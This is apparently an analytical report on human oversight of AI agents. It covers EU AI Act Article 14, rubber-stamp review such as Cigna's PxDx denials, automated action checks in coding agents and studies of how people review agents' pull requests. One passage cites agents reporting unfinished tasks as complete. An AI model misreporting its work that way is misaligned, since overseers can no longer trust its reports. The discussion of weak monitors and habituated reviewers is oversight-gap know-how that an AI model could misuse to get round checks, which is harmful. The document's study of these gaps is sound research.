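The case also tests Wojdyło's view that people may review reversible decisions later and selectively. Cigna can reverse a denial by paying the bill. But it estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so a review limited to appeals would miss the other 95%. Wojdyło also recommends testing a sample of unchallenged decisions, which would matter much more here.

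### Whether a weak check is worth having

Defenders of sign-off can reply that an imperfect reviewer is still better than none. Green's own survey includes a favourable example from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. Sign-off also leaves a record, and Cigna's monthly counts of each doctor's PxDx cases helped journalists work out the scale of the denials.

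The argument that signing deters careless decisions is weaker. Cigna's doctors signed the denials, but ProPublica reported that some denied tens of thousands of claims a month.

One way to apply Green's argument about false security is to consider what would happen without the reviewer. Suppose she catches one in twenty of a hiring agent's wrongful rejections. If the employer would have used the agent anyway, she has helped one applicant. But if the law allows the agent only because she reviews its decisions, the other nineteen are worse off than if the employer had not used it. A weak check can therefore be a useful extra precaution but a poor reason to permit a system.

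### Staffing and design

Another reply is that reviewers fail because of how employers organise the work. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) is about Debby Day, who worked for Cigna for nearly 15 years. She reviewed requests for approval before treatment, a process separate from PxDx, and said she often found the wrong name, body part or disease in the files. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient when her newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the mistake, preventing an almost certain denial. She said her managers put her on a performance improvement plan and told her to work faster.

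This is one doctor's account, but it suggests that a competent reviewer can catch serious errors if she has the time to look for them. Mitchell and colleagues likewise think that better design and working conditions would help. Their proposals include:

- having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation;
- planting known errors in the agent's output, and giving reviewers who miss them a break or more training;
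- moving people between tasks, and having them regularly do the work without AI;
- keeping the review separate from anyone who benefits from approval.

They also suggest that an agent complete a logical unit of work and then present all the changes together. This resembles end-of-task sign-off, so they object to such a review only when it is the sole form of oversight. They acknowledge that measuring reviewers' performance is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse.

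Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and the user has to authorise them while keeping track of a long plan. They are responding to some people's expectation that reviewers will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines.

Green says that how far such measures can help is an open empirical question. Asking people to make a preliminary decision first can improve results, but he doubts that training and design can solve the whole problem. Cost is another obstacle. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped to create PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial manually would mean hiring many more medical directors.

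### Green's alternative

Critics who reject human oversight need to propose an alternative, since removing the reviewer would leave the system unsupervised. Green proposes "institutional oversight", which requires an agency to justify a system, and test any human oversight it plans to rely on, before using the system. He does not want governments to leave algorithms unsupervised or to give them up altogether.

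The agency would begin by ruling out uses that no reviewer could make acceptable. Green includes facial recognition by the police among these. It would then consider how much individual judgment the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, based on rigorous and transparent tests. His recommendations depend on the combination:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
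|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide by default, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mostly or entirely decides | People decide by default, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency would need evidence that the combination is effective. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, followed by experiments with the professionals who would use the system. The agency would adopt the algorithm only if people proved able to oversee it and made better decisions with it. It would then keep monitoring how people used the algorithm, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

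The agency would also have to publish its justification and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the City Council's approval before using surveillance technology.

Suppose a city wants an agent to rank applications for public housing and an official to sign each list. Under Green's proposal, the city could first give officials lists that contain known mistakes and count how many they correct. If they approved most of the faulty lists, the city could not present the signature as a safeguard. AESIA's forced errors are similar, but they are used to train and assess individual overseers, whereas the city would use Green's tests to decide whether to adopt the system.

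Green designed this process for governments. A private employer could run the same tests, but it has no elected council to approve the results. Agents also change often, so a trial with one model may be a poor guide to how well people can oversee its replacement.

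## The view that oversight must come before and during the task

Green wants agencies to test human oversight before they adopt a system. Other writers also want people to step in earlier, but during an agent's everyday use. In their view, people have limited attention. Approving every step wastes it on routine actions, and a single approval at the end may come too late to change much. They therefore want people to concentrate on the agent's limits, its plan and the few actions with serious consequences.

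Supporters differ on how to oversee agents before and during a task. Baum and colleagues emphasise rules that a person writes in advance, *AI Agents Under EU Law* would set the form of oversight for each action, and Anthropic has a second AI model review most actions.

### Anticipatory oversight

Baum and colleagues use the example of a research-group leader whose agent manages her correspondence. It handles dozens of messages an hour, answering routine ones, scheduling meetings and declining low-priority requests. Over a week it declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a clash with an earlier booking. But because students tend to ask at short notice, it turns them down disproportionately often.

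Permission prompts might not have helped, because each refusal looked reasonable by itself. A review at the end of the week would reveal the pattern, but only after the students had missed their meetings. Baum and colleagues conclude that she has to tell the agent beforehand what matters to her. She does this in a "normative agenda", a documented set of conditions for the agent's work, with four kinds of content:

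- purposes, including which one comes first when two conflict;
- authorisation boundaries, such as data the agent may not use or people it may not contact;
- considerations for cases that no rule settles, such as her commitment to supervising students;
- escalation triggers, which are conditions for handing a decision back to her, such as high uncertainty or an unfamiliar situation.

Oversight then runs in a cycle. The overseer writes the agenda and may test it in simulated runs before the agent works under it. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did across many actions and revises the agenda where it was too vague or too permissive. The escalation triggers bring her back in during the task, so anticipatory oversight supplements live intervention.

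An agenda also has to be enforced. Baum and colleagues would combine training with restrictions inside the agent and barriers around it. The barriers matter because a model may not follow a written instruction. *AI Agents Under EU Law* gives the example of an agent that summarises emails, whose access should let it read messages but not send or delete them.

#### The design requirements and Article 14

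Baum and colleagues set three requirements for the technology, and match them to the abilities that Article 14(4) of the AI Act requires a provider to give overseers:

| Requirement | What it means | Matching point in Article 14(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Articulability | A person can express the agenda as reasons with exceptions, and not only as a fixed list of rules | (c) Interpret the output |
| Inspectability | A person can compare the agent's conduct, over many actions, with the agenda | (a) Understand and monitor the system |
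| Modifiability | Revisions reach the agent promptly and reliably | (d) Override the output and (e) stop the system, with the help of safeguards that call in a person |

Point (a) is the most convincing match, since a person who can see patterns across hundreds of actions is monitoring the system's operation. Point (d) fits less well because it concerns the power to override an output "in any particular situation", whereas a revised agenda changes only what the agent does next. Baum and Laux accept that rules set in advance shape the process and not the individual decision. Compliance with points (d) and (e) would therefore depend mostly on the escalation triggers and a working stop control, which operate during the task.

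Baum and colleagues do not match any requirement to point (b), which concerns automation bias. Yet someone who inspects an agent's logs every week could become as complacent as someone who approves its finished work.

They also doubt that current agents meet the requirements. They cite Shapira and colleagues, who tested live agents for weaknesses and catalogued eleven kinds of failure, including reporting unfinished tasks as complete. They argue that organisations should postpone using a high-risk agent if it needs anticipatory oversight that the technology cannot support, but they leave open whether using it anyway would breach Article 14.

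### Graduated oversight

*AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes deciding how much oversight an action needs just before the agent takes it. Depending on the type of action and the circumstances at that moment, this could be a later audit, monitoring by a supervisor or approval in advance. For example, when an agent uses a credit-scoring model, a score close to the pass mark is more likely to give a wrong result than a very high score, so the case needs closer oversight.

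Suppose a bank's agent is preparing loan offers. When it proposes an action, a control outside the agent estimates the risk. The agent may look up a customer's address without asking, and the bank can audit that later, but an offer based on a borderline score waits for a credit officer. Meanwhile, the agent continues with work that does not depend on her decision. Once she has decided, the control reassesses the waiting steps in case circumstances have changed.

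*AI Agents Under EU Law* distinguishes permission from authority. A permission control blocks actions the agent may not take. Authority concerns whether the right person has exercised informed judgment over a consequential action the agent may take. An IT technician could give the bank's agent permission to send offers, but that would not make the technician a suitable person to approve a loan.

This reading of the law goes further than its text. Article 14(3) ties oversight measures to the risks, autonomy and context of the "high-risk AI system", and does not mention individual actions. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, argues that agents should nevertheless be overseen action by action, because a model that performed well in tests can still issue a destructive command. It also acknowledges that the Act prescribes no technical architecture for oversight. *AI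 Agents Under EU Law* interprets Article 14 as requiring graduated oversight, but concedes that no existing control system fully provides it.

Judging actions one at a time can also miss harm that comes from a pattern of actions. None of the refusals by the research-group leader's agent was risky enough to need her approval, but together they caused harm. *Regulating AI Agents* makes a similar point about conventional safeguards against misuse, which work best on a single harmful request and much less well when harm builds up over many steps.

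### Automated checks

Claude Code's plan mode shifts users' attention from individual steps to the overall strategy, which is where Anthropic says they most want to exercise judgment. Anthropic also trains Claude to pause when a user's intention is unclear. Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. The agent therefore often determines when a person becomes involved.

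Auto mode goes further by reducing the number of permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, an automated check reviews each action for potential harm, such as deleting many files, before the agent takes it. The agent proceeds if the action seems safe, but if it seems risky, the check blocks it and the agent has to find another approach.

A risky action may not reach a person. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* reports that the system asks the user only after repeatedly blocking the agent's actions. The bank's credit officer would see every borderline offer under graduated oversight, but with this kind of check she might not be asked about any of them unless the check repeatedly blocked the agent.

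The main arguments for this arrangement are speed and accuracy. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, argues on Anthropic's behalf that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Hightower (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own study, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%.

The change can make a company's rules inaccurate. Hightower warns that a control stating that "the developer approves each action" is no longer true once auto mode is the default. InfoQ (2026) quotes Mykola Kondratiuk, a director at the games company Playtika, as saying that most governance documents still name a human as the approver.

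### Whether an automated check can be human oversight

Article 14 requires that "natural persons", meaning human beings, be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. A coding agent is usually not a high-risk system, so developers can generally use auto mode without having to ask whether its check meets this requirement. An employer whose hiring agent had a similar check would have to answer that question.

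Article 14(3) provides an argument for automated checks, because it allows oversight measures that the provider builds into the system. If a check reduces 300 actions to the five that most need a recruiter's judgment, she may oversee the agent better than if she had to approve all 300. The purpose of oversight under Article 14(2) is to reduce risks, so a check that catches more of the dangerous actions also serves that purpose.

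Some writers go further. In the discussion under Phiri's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), another post on a Commission forum, Remy Wehrung suggests that a person need not carry out every oversight activity, and that automated supervisors could ensure that human oversight remains available and effective. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. On this reading, the recruiter could leave the agent running as long as she could still overrule it, although the paper adds that a regulator would struggle to verify that ability.

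The argument against relying on a second AI model starts from paragraph 4, which gives the five abilities to the people "to whom human oversight is assigned". A model is not one of those people, however accurate it is. In the forum discussion, Mototsugu Shiraki replies to Wehrung that automated monitoring can verify that an oversight step took place, but cannot supply the content of a human decision that nobody recorded. It also cannot supply a decision that nobody made. A detailed log doesn't solve this, since *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) treats even a well-structured record as possible evidence of oversight, not as fulfilment of the duty.

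*AI Agents Under EU Law* adds that Article 14 requires effective oversight during use, and that designing a system to allow oversight is not enough. The check can also wrongly let an action through, and if the recruiter sees only the actions it blocks, she cannot notice the mistake.

On the more persuasive reading, an automated check can support human oversight but cannot provide all of it. The employer would still need a person who can see both what the check allows and what it blocks, and who can stop the agent early enough to make a difference.

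The laws on individual decisions are less open to dispute. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a rejection by one AI system would still be "solely" automated if only another AI system checked it. Under the ICO's draft guidance in the UK, rules written in advance cannot replace a person's review of each case.

### Who the overseer would be

If an automated check reviews most of an agent's actions, the human overseer could be the user who started the task, the administrator who set the rules, or someone at the provider. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority.

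The user is closest to the agent's work and can usually stop it. But a recruiter who starts a hiring agent and hears from it only when something has gone wrong may know too little to intervene. She could be the overseer if her employer trained her for the role and gave her a usable view of the task.

An administrator might decide what the agent may do in every recruiter's sessions. Baum and Laux consider this different from ordinary product design if the rules are for a particular deployment and the administrator revises them after inspecting how the system behaves. Even then, they count the administrator as a human overseer only if the administrator is prepared and able to intervene effectively. An administrator who never looks at individual tasks resembles what Wojdyło's article in In Principle calls a "human in command", who controls whether an organisation uses a system but does not supervise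 the specific process.

The provider builds the check and chooses its default settings, which strongly influence what reaches a person. Baum and colleagues therefore allow that providers may share in anticipatory oversight. But an employer that keeps the provider's defaults has not assigned the role to anyone.

The arrangement that fits the Act best makes a named administrator responsible for the limits and a named user responsible for decisions during the task. Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a "substantial modification" can become a provider, and Baum and colleagues regard it as an open question whether an employer writing its own agenda could count as making one.

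#### How responsibility can thin out

Dividing the work can leave everyone with an excuse. The user can say that the check allowed the action, the administrator can say that the settings were the provider's defaults, and the provider can say that the employer chose to use the agent for hiring.

Baum and colleagues reply that one person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it. The person who set the agenda must explain any harm that her role obliged her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. If the agenda was reasonable but the agent failed to follow it, the provider must also explain the harm. They call this duty to explain "strict moral answerability" and separate it from blame, which depends on fault.

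This is a moral theory and does not determine who must pay compensation. It also covers only one person supervising one or more agents. Baum and colleagues say it would need further work to cover an institution or several people who share oversight. Employers and banks are institutions, so the theory does not yet cover many of the cases where Article 14 matters most.

Data protection law is clearer about organisations. In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority published guidance on AI agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* summarises its position: an organisation that deploys an agent and decides why and how personal data is processed remains legally responsible, even when the agent acts autonomously. But the organisation's responsibility does not ensure that any individual was in a position to prevent the harm.

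### What rules set in advance can miss

Baum and colleagues do not expect a complete agenda, because nobody can list every situation an agent will meet. General considerations can guide the agent where no rule applies, and an escalation trigger can make it ask for help in an unfamiliar situation. But a trigger works only if the agent, or something monitoring it, recognises the situation as unfamiliar, and declining one more meeting would not have looked unusual.

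Revising the agenda later helps the next people affected more than those whose treatment revealed the problem. The research-group leader can apologise to her students and offer new dates, but an applicant whom a hiring agent rejected because of a career break may never get a second chance at that job. The first version of an agenda is likely to have gaps, so for decisions like this, good rules strengthen the case for a review before the result takes effect.

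Baum and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach could create an illusion of control. An organisation might produce a well-written agenda and regular inspection reports without changing what the agent does. They think their design requirements would make such "oversight theatre" easier to identify, but would not prevent it. Inspection also takes sustained attention, and they expect it to fail if the inspector lacks time and good tools, so tired or hurried reviewers remain a problem even when oversight happens earlier.

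### Singapore's approval points

Someone also has to decide which actions are consequential enough to need human involvement. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives organisations a starting list. IMDA released the framework in January and updated it on 20 May (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

IMDA sides with those who would use people's attention selectively. It considers continuous human oversight of all agents' work "impractical at scale", and recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, which may include:

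- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law;
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, making payments or sending communications;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- actions that users themselves want to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

Under this list, sending communications counts as irreversible, so a hiring agent would need approval before it emailed 390 rejected applicants. The employer would have to choose between separate approvals, which could exhaust the recruiter, and one approval for the whole batch, which could hide individual mistakes.

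IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, and suggests requiring a written justification for high-risk actions. Letting the person edit a complex plan may be better than offering only "approve" and "reject". If no supervisor is reachable, the system should refuse the action by default. Automated monitoring, including agents that monitor other agents, should complement human oversight.

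IMDA also suggests that organisations audit their approvals by measuring how quickly people respond and how often they reject or change an agent's actions, since a low rate of rejections and changes may be a sign of rubber-stamping. As with Hennis's similar test, a low rate could also mean that the agent is usually right.

One of IMDA's case studies is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. By default, it can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. A developer can permanently approve a type of command for a project, but CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command of that type looks suspicious. Claude Code's auto mode would normally block a suspicious command and let the agent try something else.

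X0PA, which sells AI agents for recruitment, is an example closer to the AI Act's high-risk uses. Its customers' recruiters make the shortlisting and final selection decisions. They see the reasons for each ranking and are trained to spot likely errors, such as misreading an unconventional career. The case study describes how the process should work but doesn't report how often recruiters change a ranking.

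AESIA's advice that a person validate each action looks stricter than IMDA's framework, but the two are close if an "action" means a result that affects someone, because IMDA also wants human approval for final decisions in high-risk domains. IMDA's framework also includes approval at the end of a task. In its case study of PwC Singapore, agents draft sections of internal reports, and specialists must check and approve the drafts before anyone relies on them.

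## What people review when agents do the work

Singapore's framework and other proposals for earlier oversight recommend that people save their attention for plans and consequential actions. Usage data from companies that sell agents, interviews with developers and the public history of code repositories give some idea of what people look at in practice. Nearly all of this evidence comes from software development.

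### Approvals and interruptions

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and other agents built on Anthropic's models. Claude Code users could approve actions one by one or let the agent run without manual approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions chose it in over 40%.

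Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around ten sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

Anthropic explains both trends as a change of strategy. New users judge each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, users move from being in the loop for each action to being on the loop for the whole turn.

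The reasons people interrupted Claude only partly support this explanation. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came from users who had enough help to continue on their own. Many interruptions were therefore not responses to a mistake. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories, and the researchers could not read the underlying conversations because of privacy rules.

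Another weakness of the comparison by experience is that people who reached 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached that number by early 2026 was an unusually heavy user.

The median turn was also only about 45 seconds long, short enough to watch easily. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. The interruption rate covers turns of every length, so it does not show whether people kept watching the long ones.

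For other companies' agents, the researchers could examine only individual actions, known as tool calls. They found signs of human involvement in 87% of calls on very simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex tasks. One reason may be that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Complex tasks may also come more often from experienced users, who give agents more independence.

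### Prompts and plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents.

Most approval requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. An approval rate of 97% therefore does not prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of inattention, because every tester saw a command they should have refused.

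The contrast with plans is more informative. At a permission prompt, a developer may have to judge a line of technical instructions out of context, whereas with a plan she decides which approach she prefers, which is usually something she knows about. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work because the agent has not built anything yet. However, a user may reject a plan because she has changed her mind or wants to add a feature, so the 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, not that they find that many faulty.

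The 97% also leaves out everything that users had already exempted from review. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions begin with permission checks switched off. Some 62% of users had at some point switched the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without approval.

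Many of these rules were very broad. If a developer allows every command that begins with "python", the agent can run any Python program it writes, including one that deletes files. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI had written the same rule for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

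### What the default settings show a person

Anthropic responded to these habits by making auto mode the default. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its main individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user had set a different default. In October, Anthropic announced that the following week auto mode would become the default in most of its apps on the same plans. It was to notify large organisations on its Enterprise plan before the change reached them.

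OpenAI has kept a more cautious default for Codex. *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions guide, recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks. In this mode, the agent freely edits files in its workspace and runs routine local commands, but asks before it uses the internet or acts outside the workspace. Desktop app users have to turn on automatic review in the settings before they can select it.

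Even under this default, a person sees only a small part of the work. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by agents at OpenAI. In 9,280 of them, the agent stayed inside its sandbox, the restricted area where it needs no permission. The other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. Under automatic review, a second agent approved 713 of these and refused seven. The working agent found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases, so only three reached a person.

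A developer who answered every prompt herself would thus have approved or rejected about 7% of the agent's actions, compared with 0.03% if she had used automatic review. Neither figure is necessarily too low, since most actions inside the sandbox are harmless, but a company that relies on permission prompts for oversight should know how few actions they cover.

Cursor, another coding tool, goes further than OpenAI. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes automatic review as the safest useful setting for most people. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's documentation, recorded automatic review as the default in June.

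Cursor also introduced the setting through the approval prompt. According to a reply in the forum thread *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, the card asking a user to approve a command includes a box labelled "Enable Auto-review", already ticked. If she clicks "Run" without unticking it, she approves the command and also lets most later ones run without her approval. Someone who approves prompts out of habit would be especially likely to miss the box. In *Run mode not respected*, Paul_Boudreaux complained that this design violated users' consent. The reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, called the box an "intentional nudge".

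Agents that manage live computer systems can have stricter settings than coding agents. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes an agent that investigates a fault, proposes a repair and by default waits for approval before carrying it out. Microsoft recommends the autonomous setting for trusted recurring tasks and for systems that customers do not depend on. The difference is reasonable because a bad repair to a live system does harm immediately, while a coding agent's change usually has to be merged first.

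### Teams that receive finished work

With fewer prompts during the task, more depends on the review at the end. Vorwerck describes how Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests. His team gives agents overnight tasks with a measurable target, such as improving a score on the team's driving tests, so the agent can measure whether each attempt helped. At Adobe, a team that maintains product pages for more than 90 countries has agents build and check the pages, and its engineers receive finished pull requests.

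Zhou's morning review may be his only involvement in seven hours of work after he gives the initial instructions. During the day, he also runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks on them when he needs to.

The same engineers still check some actions themselves. When Claude reviews a colleague's code for Zhou, Zhou reads the review before sending it. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, checks every action by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These exceptions resemble the actions that IMDA lists as needing human approval.

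Anthropic published these accounts to promote auto mode, so they show that selective oversight is possible but not how common it is. Anthropic also reports that auto mode's users on business plans produce about 25% more pull requests, though more productive teams may have adopted it first. If auto mode does cause the increase, it also gives reviewers more work.

### How experienced developers oversee agents

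Usage data records clicks but not what people were thinking. To study this, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents for professional work at least weekly, and 13 had seven or more years of programming experience. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The researchers found four forms of oversight:

| Form | What developers did | What made it difficult |
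|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Wrote standing instructions and lists of forbidden actions | Many felt they had little real control, and some did not know how their company had set up the agent |
| Co-planning | Drafted plans with the agent, split up tasks and sometimes wrote part of the code as a guide | They could not tell in advance how much detail the agent needed |
| Real-time monitoring | Glanced at logs or the agent's written reasoning, and stopped it if something seemed wrong | The reasoning could be confidently wrong, and correcting the agent mid-task often failed |
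| Post hoc review | Read the changed code, ran tests and asked for corrections | They had not written the code, and each correction meant another review |

The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a task, so the four-part scheme partly reflects their questions. The scheme still shows that much oversight happens before the agent starts. Developers put effort into plans to have less to repair afterwards.

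Participants rarely monitored agents live, and most never set out to read the agent's reasoning as it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because participants divided large jobs into small tasks that an agent finished quickly, so they could wait and check the result. Some relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. One participant found it more effective to stop the agent and start again with a better prompt than to redirect it.

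Skipping live monitoring is easier to defend for a two-minute task than for Zhou's overnight tasks. The interviews took place before auto mode existed, and the researchers note that longer tasks need separate study.

How closely participants reviewed an agent's work after a task varied with the stakes. One participant read and approved every line of code for a larger system because colleagues would make decisions that relied on his understanding of it. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype he needed only for a demonstration.

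#### Four shortcuts

Participants could not examine everything an agent produced, and Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that they used when reviewing finished work.

One shortcut was to treat the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. A participant said he looked at the plan and the final result but did not care what happened in between. This saves time, but an agent can depart from its plan or carry out a sensible one badly. The shortcut also complicates the case for moving oversight earlier, because a developer who studies the plan and likes it may then read the code less carefully, so the early check partly replaces the later one.

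Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One had his agent run agreed tests and show him the results, because the results were easier to review than the code. Another argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to read the code. As he recognised, this is a high standard, because people would have to make sure the tests covered everything the customer wanted. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both. In the discount-code task, an agent might test that customers can no longer use the same discount code twice, but never test what happens when a customer combines two different ones.

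A third habit was to skim file names, function names or the agent's summary of its changes for anything odd. One participant asked the agent to draw a diagram of how data moved through a large pull request. A diagram can expose a missing component, but in these cases the agent supplies much of the evidence used to check its own work.

Participants tended to trust the agent in areas they did not know. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted he was no judge of Go. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

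This last shortcut is the most worrying for legal oversight because people trust the agent most with the work they are least able to check. A reviewer who could not recognise a mistake would not meet the AI Act's or the ICO's expectations of competence, even if they read every line.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. A company can reasonably decide how much checking is worthwhile for ordinary software, but it has less freedom when the law entitles a particular person to a real decision. A recruiter who checked only the agent's plan for ranking applicants would not have considered the data behind any individual rejection.

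### What pull requests record

Interviews with 17 people cannot show how common these habits are. Public code repositories cover far more cases but record less about each one.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests, or proposed code changes, made by AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, all in repositories starred by at least 100 users. About 61% had no recorded review. Of the 12,975 with a recorded review, 59% had only AI reviewers, 10% had only human reviewers and 31% had both. So about 16% of all the pull requests had a recorded review by a person.

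In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, human reviewers took part about equally often for each. The researchers compared 9,616 pull requests by agents with 5,574 by people. A review was recorded for 71% of the agents' pull requests and 65% of the human ones. People took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. Most human-written changes in these projects therefore also lacked a visible human review, which weakens the suggestion from the earlier figures that people neglect agents' work.

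People gave agents' work a different kind of attention. Among reviewed pull requests, 8% of those by agents had only human reviewers, compared with 25% of those by people. About 26% of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2% of human comments on people's work. A person may give such an instruction after reading the work carefully, but may also be passing on a problem that an automated test found.

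Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. They also counted both merged and unmerged pull requests, so the 61% does not measure how much unreviewed agent code went into use.

#### Who reviews the work that gets merged

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, give figures for merged work. They collected the pull-request histories of 2,860 public repositories used by both agents and human authors. They calculated who had reviewed each project's merged pull requests, then averaged the results across projects:

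| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | Humans' pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who had used the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The shares with no human review are close. The larger difference is that agents' work less often gets a second person's attention.

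Whether this is a problem depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the developer who gave it the task is a separate reviewer, and 40.1% of the agents' changes had at least that much independent review. If the agent is only a tool, the developer was reviewing her own work. Agarwal and colleagues consider both interpretations defensible. The AI Act does not generally require the overseer to be independent of the user, but a developer who wants the task finished may review it less critically than a colleague would. Mitchell and colleagues describe this conflict.

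Projects also appeared to choose which of the agents' changes to review. In projects that merged some work without review, people had not reviewed 69% of agents' changes to tests, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Developers who accept passing tests as proof of correct code are therefore relying on the part of the agents' work that other people check least. Skipping these reviews may still seem a sensible use of limited time, since a faulty test does not directly break the product.

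#### Whether review is getting weaker

The share of agents' merged pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, while the rate for human authors stayed at around 14%. These shares pool all pull requests, so busy projects count for more than in the averages above, which also include the early months. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that projects were at first willing to merge agents' work unchecked but came to review it much as they review people's.

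*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers approved agents' pull requests more often over time and commented less on the code. The study covers 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their latest tenth.

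Approval of human authors' pull requests fell in the same repositories, so the change was not simply growing leniency towards everyone. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller either. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time in the queue, so it does not show how long reviewers spent reading.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers had learned that the agents were reliable, had too much to review, or had begun to approve out of habit. They favour habit, combined with a growing workload, because comments fell most among the people whose approval rates rose most. But better code could produce the same pattern, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults will approve more and comment less. The agents received updates during 2025 that may have improved their code, and the researchers could not rule this out because they had no direct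 measure of its quality.

Both studies can be right, because more of the agents' pull requests may get some human review while experienced reviewers put less effort into each one. An organisation that tracked only the share of work that humans reviewed would record an improvement and miss the decline in effort.

#### Why missing comments do not prove missing review

A developer can read every line of a pull request, find nothing wrong and merge it without writing a word. Duma and colleagues count silent approvals as no review because they cannot tell from the records whether anyone read the code. People may also discuss a change in a meeting or a private chat. The person who used the agent may have approved its plan and corrected its work before the pull request existed.

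How people use each agent seems to affect how much review is visible. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 merged pull requests written by agents. Of these, 79.1% showed no visible exchange of feedback and no sign that a reviewer had edited the code. Reviewers gave feedback in 7.7% and made their own edits in another 7.7%, and the rest were unclear. But visible involvement ranged from 29 of 49 pull requests by GitHub's Copilot to one of 167 by Codex. Codex's users may do more of their checking before the pull request appears, since they are unlikely to be that much more careless.

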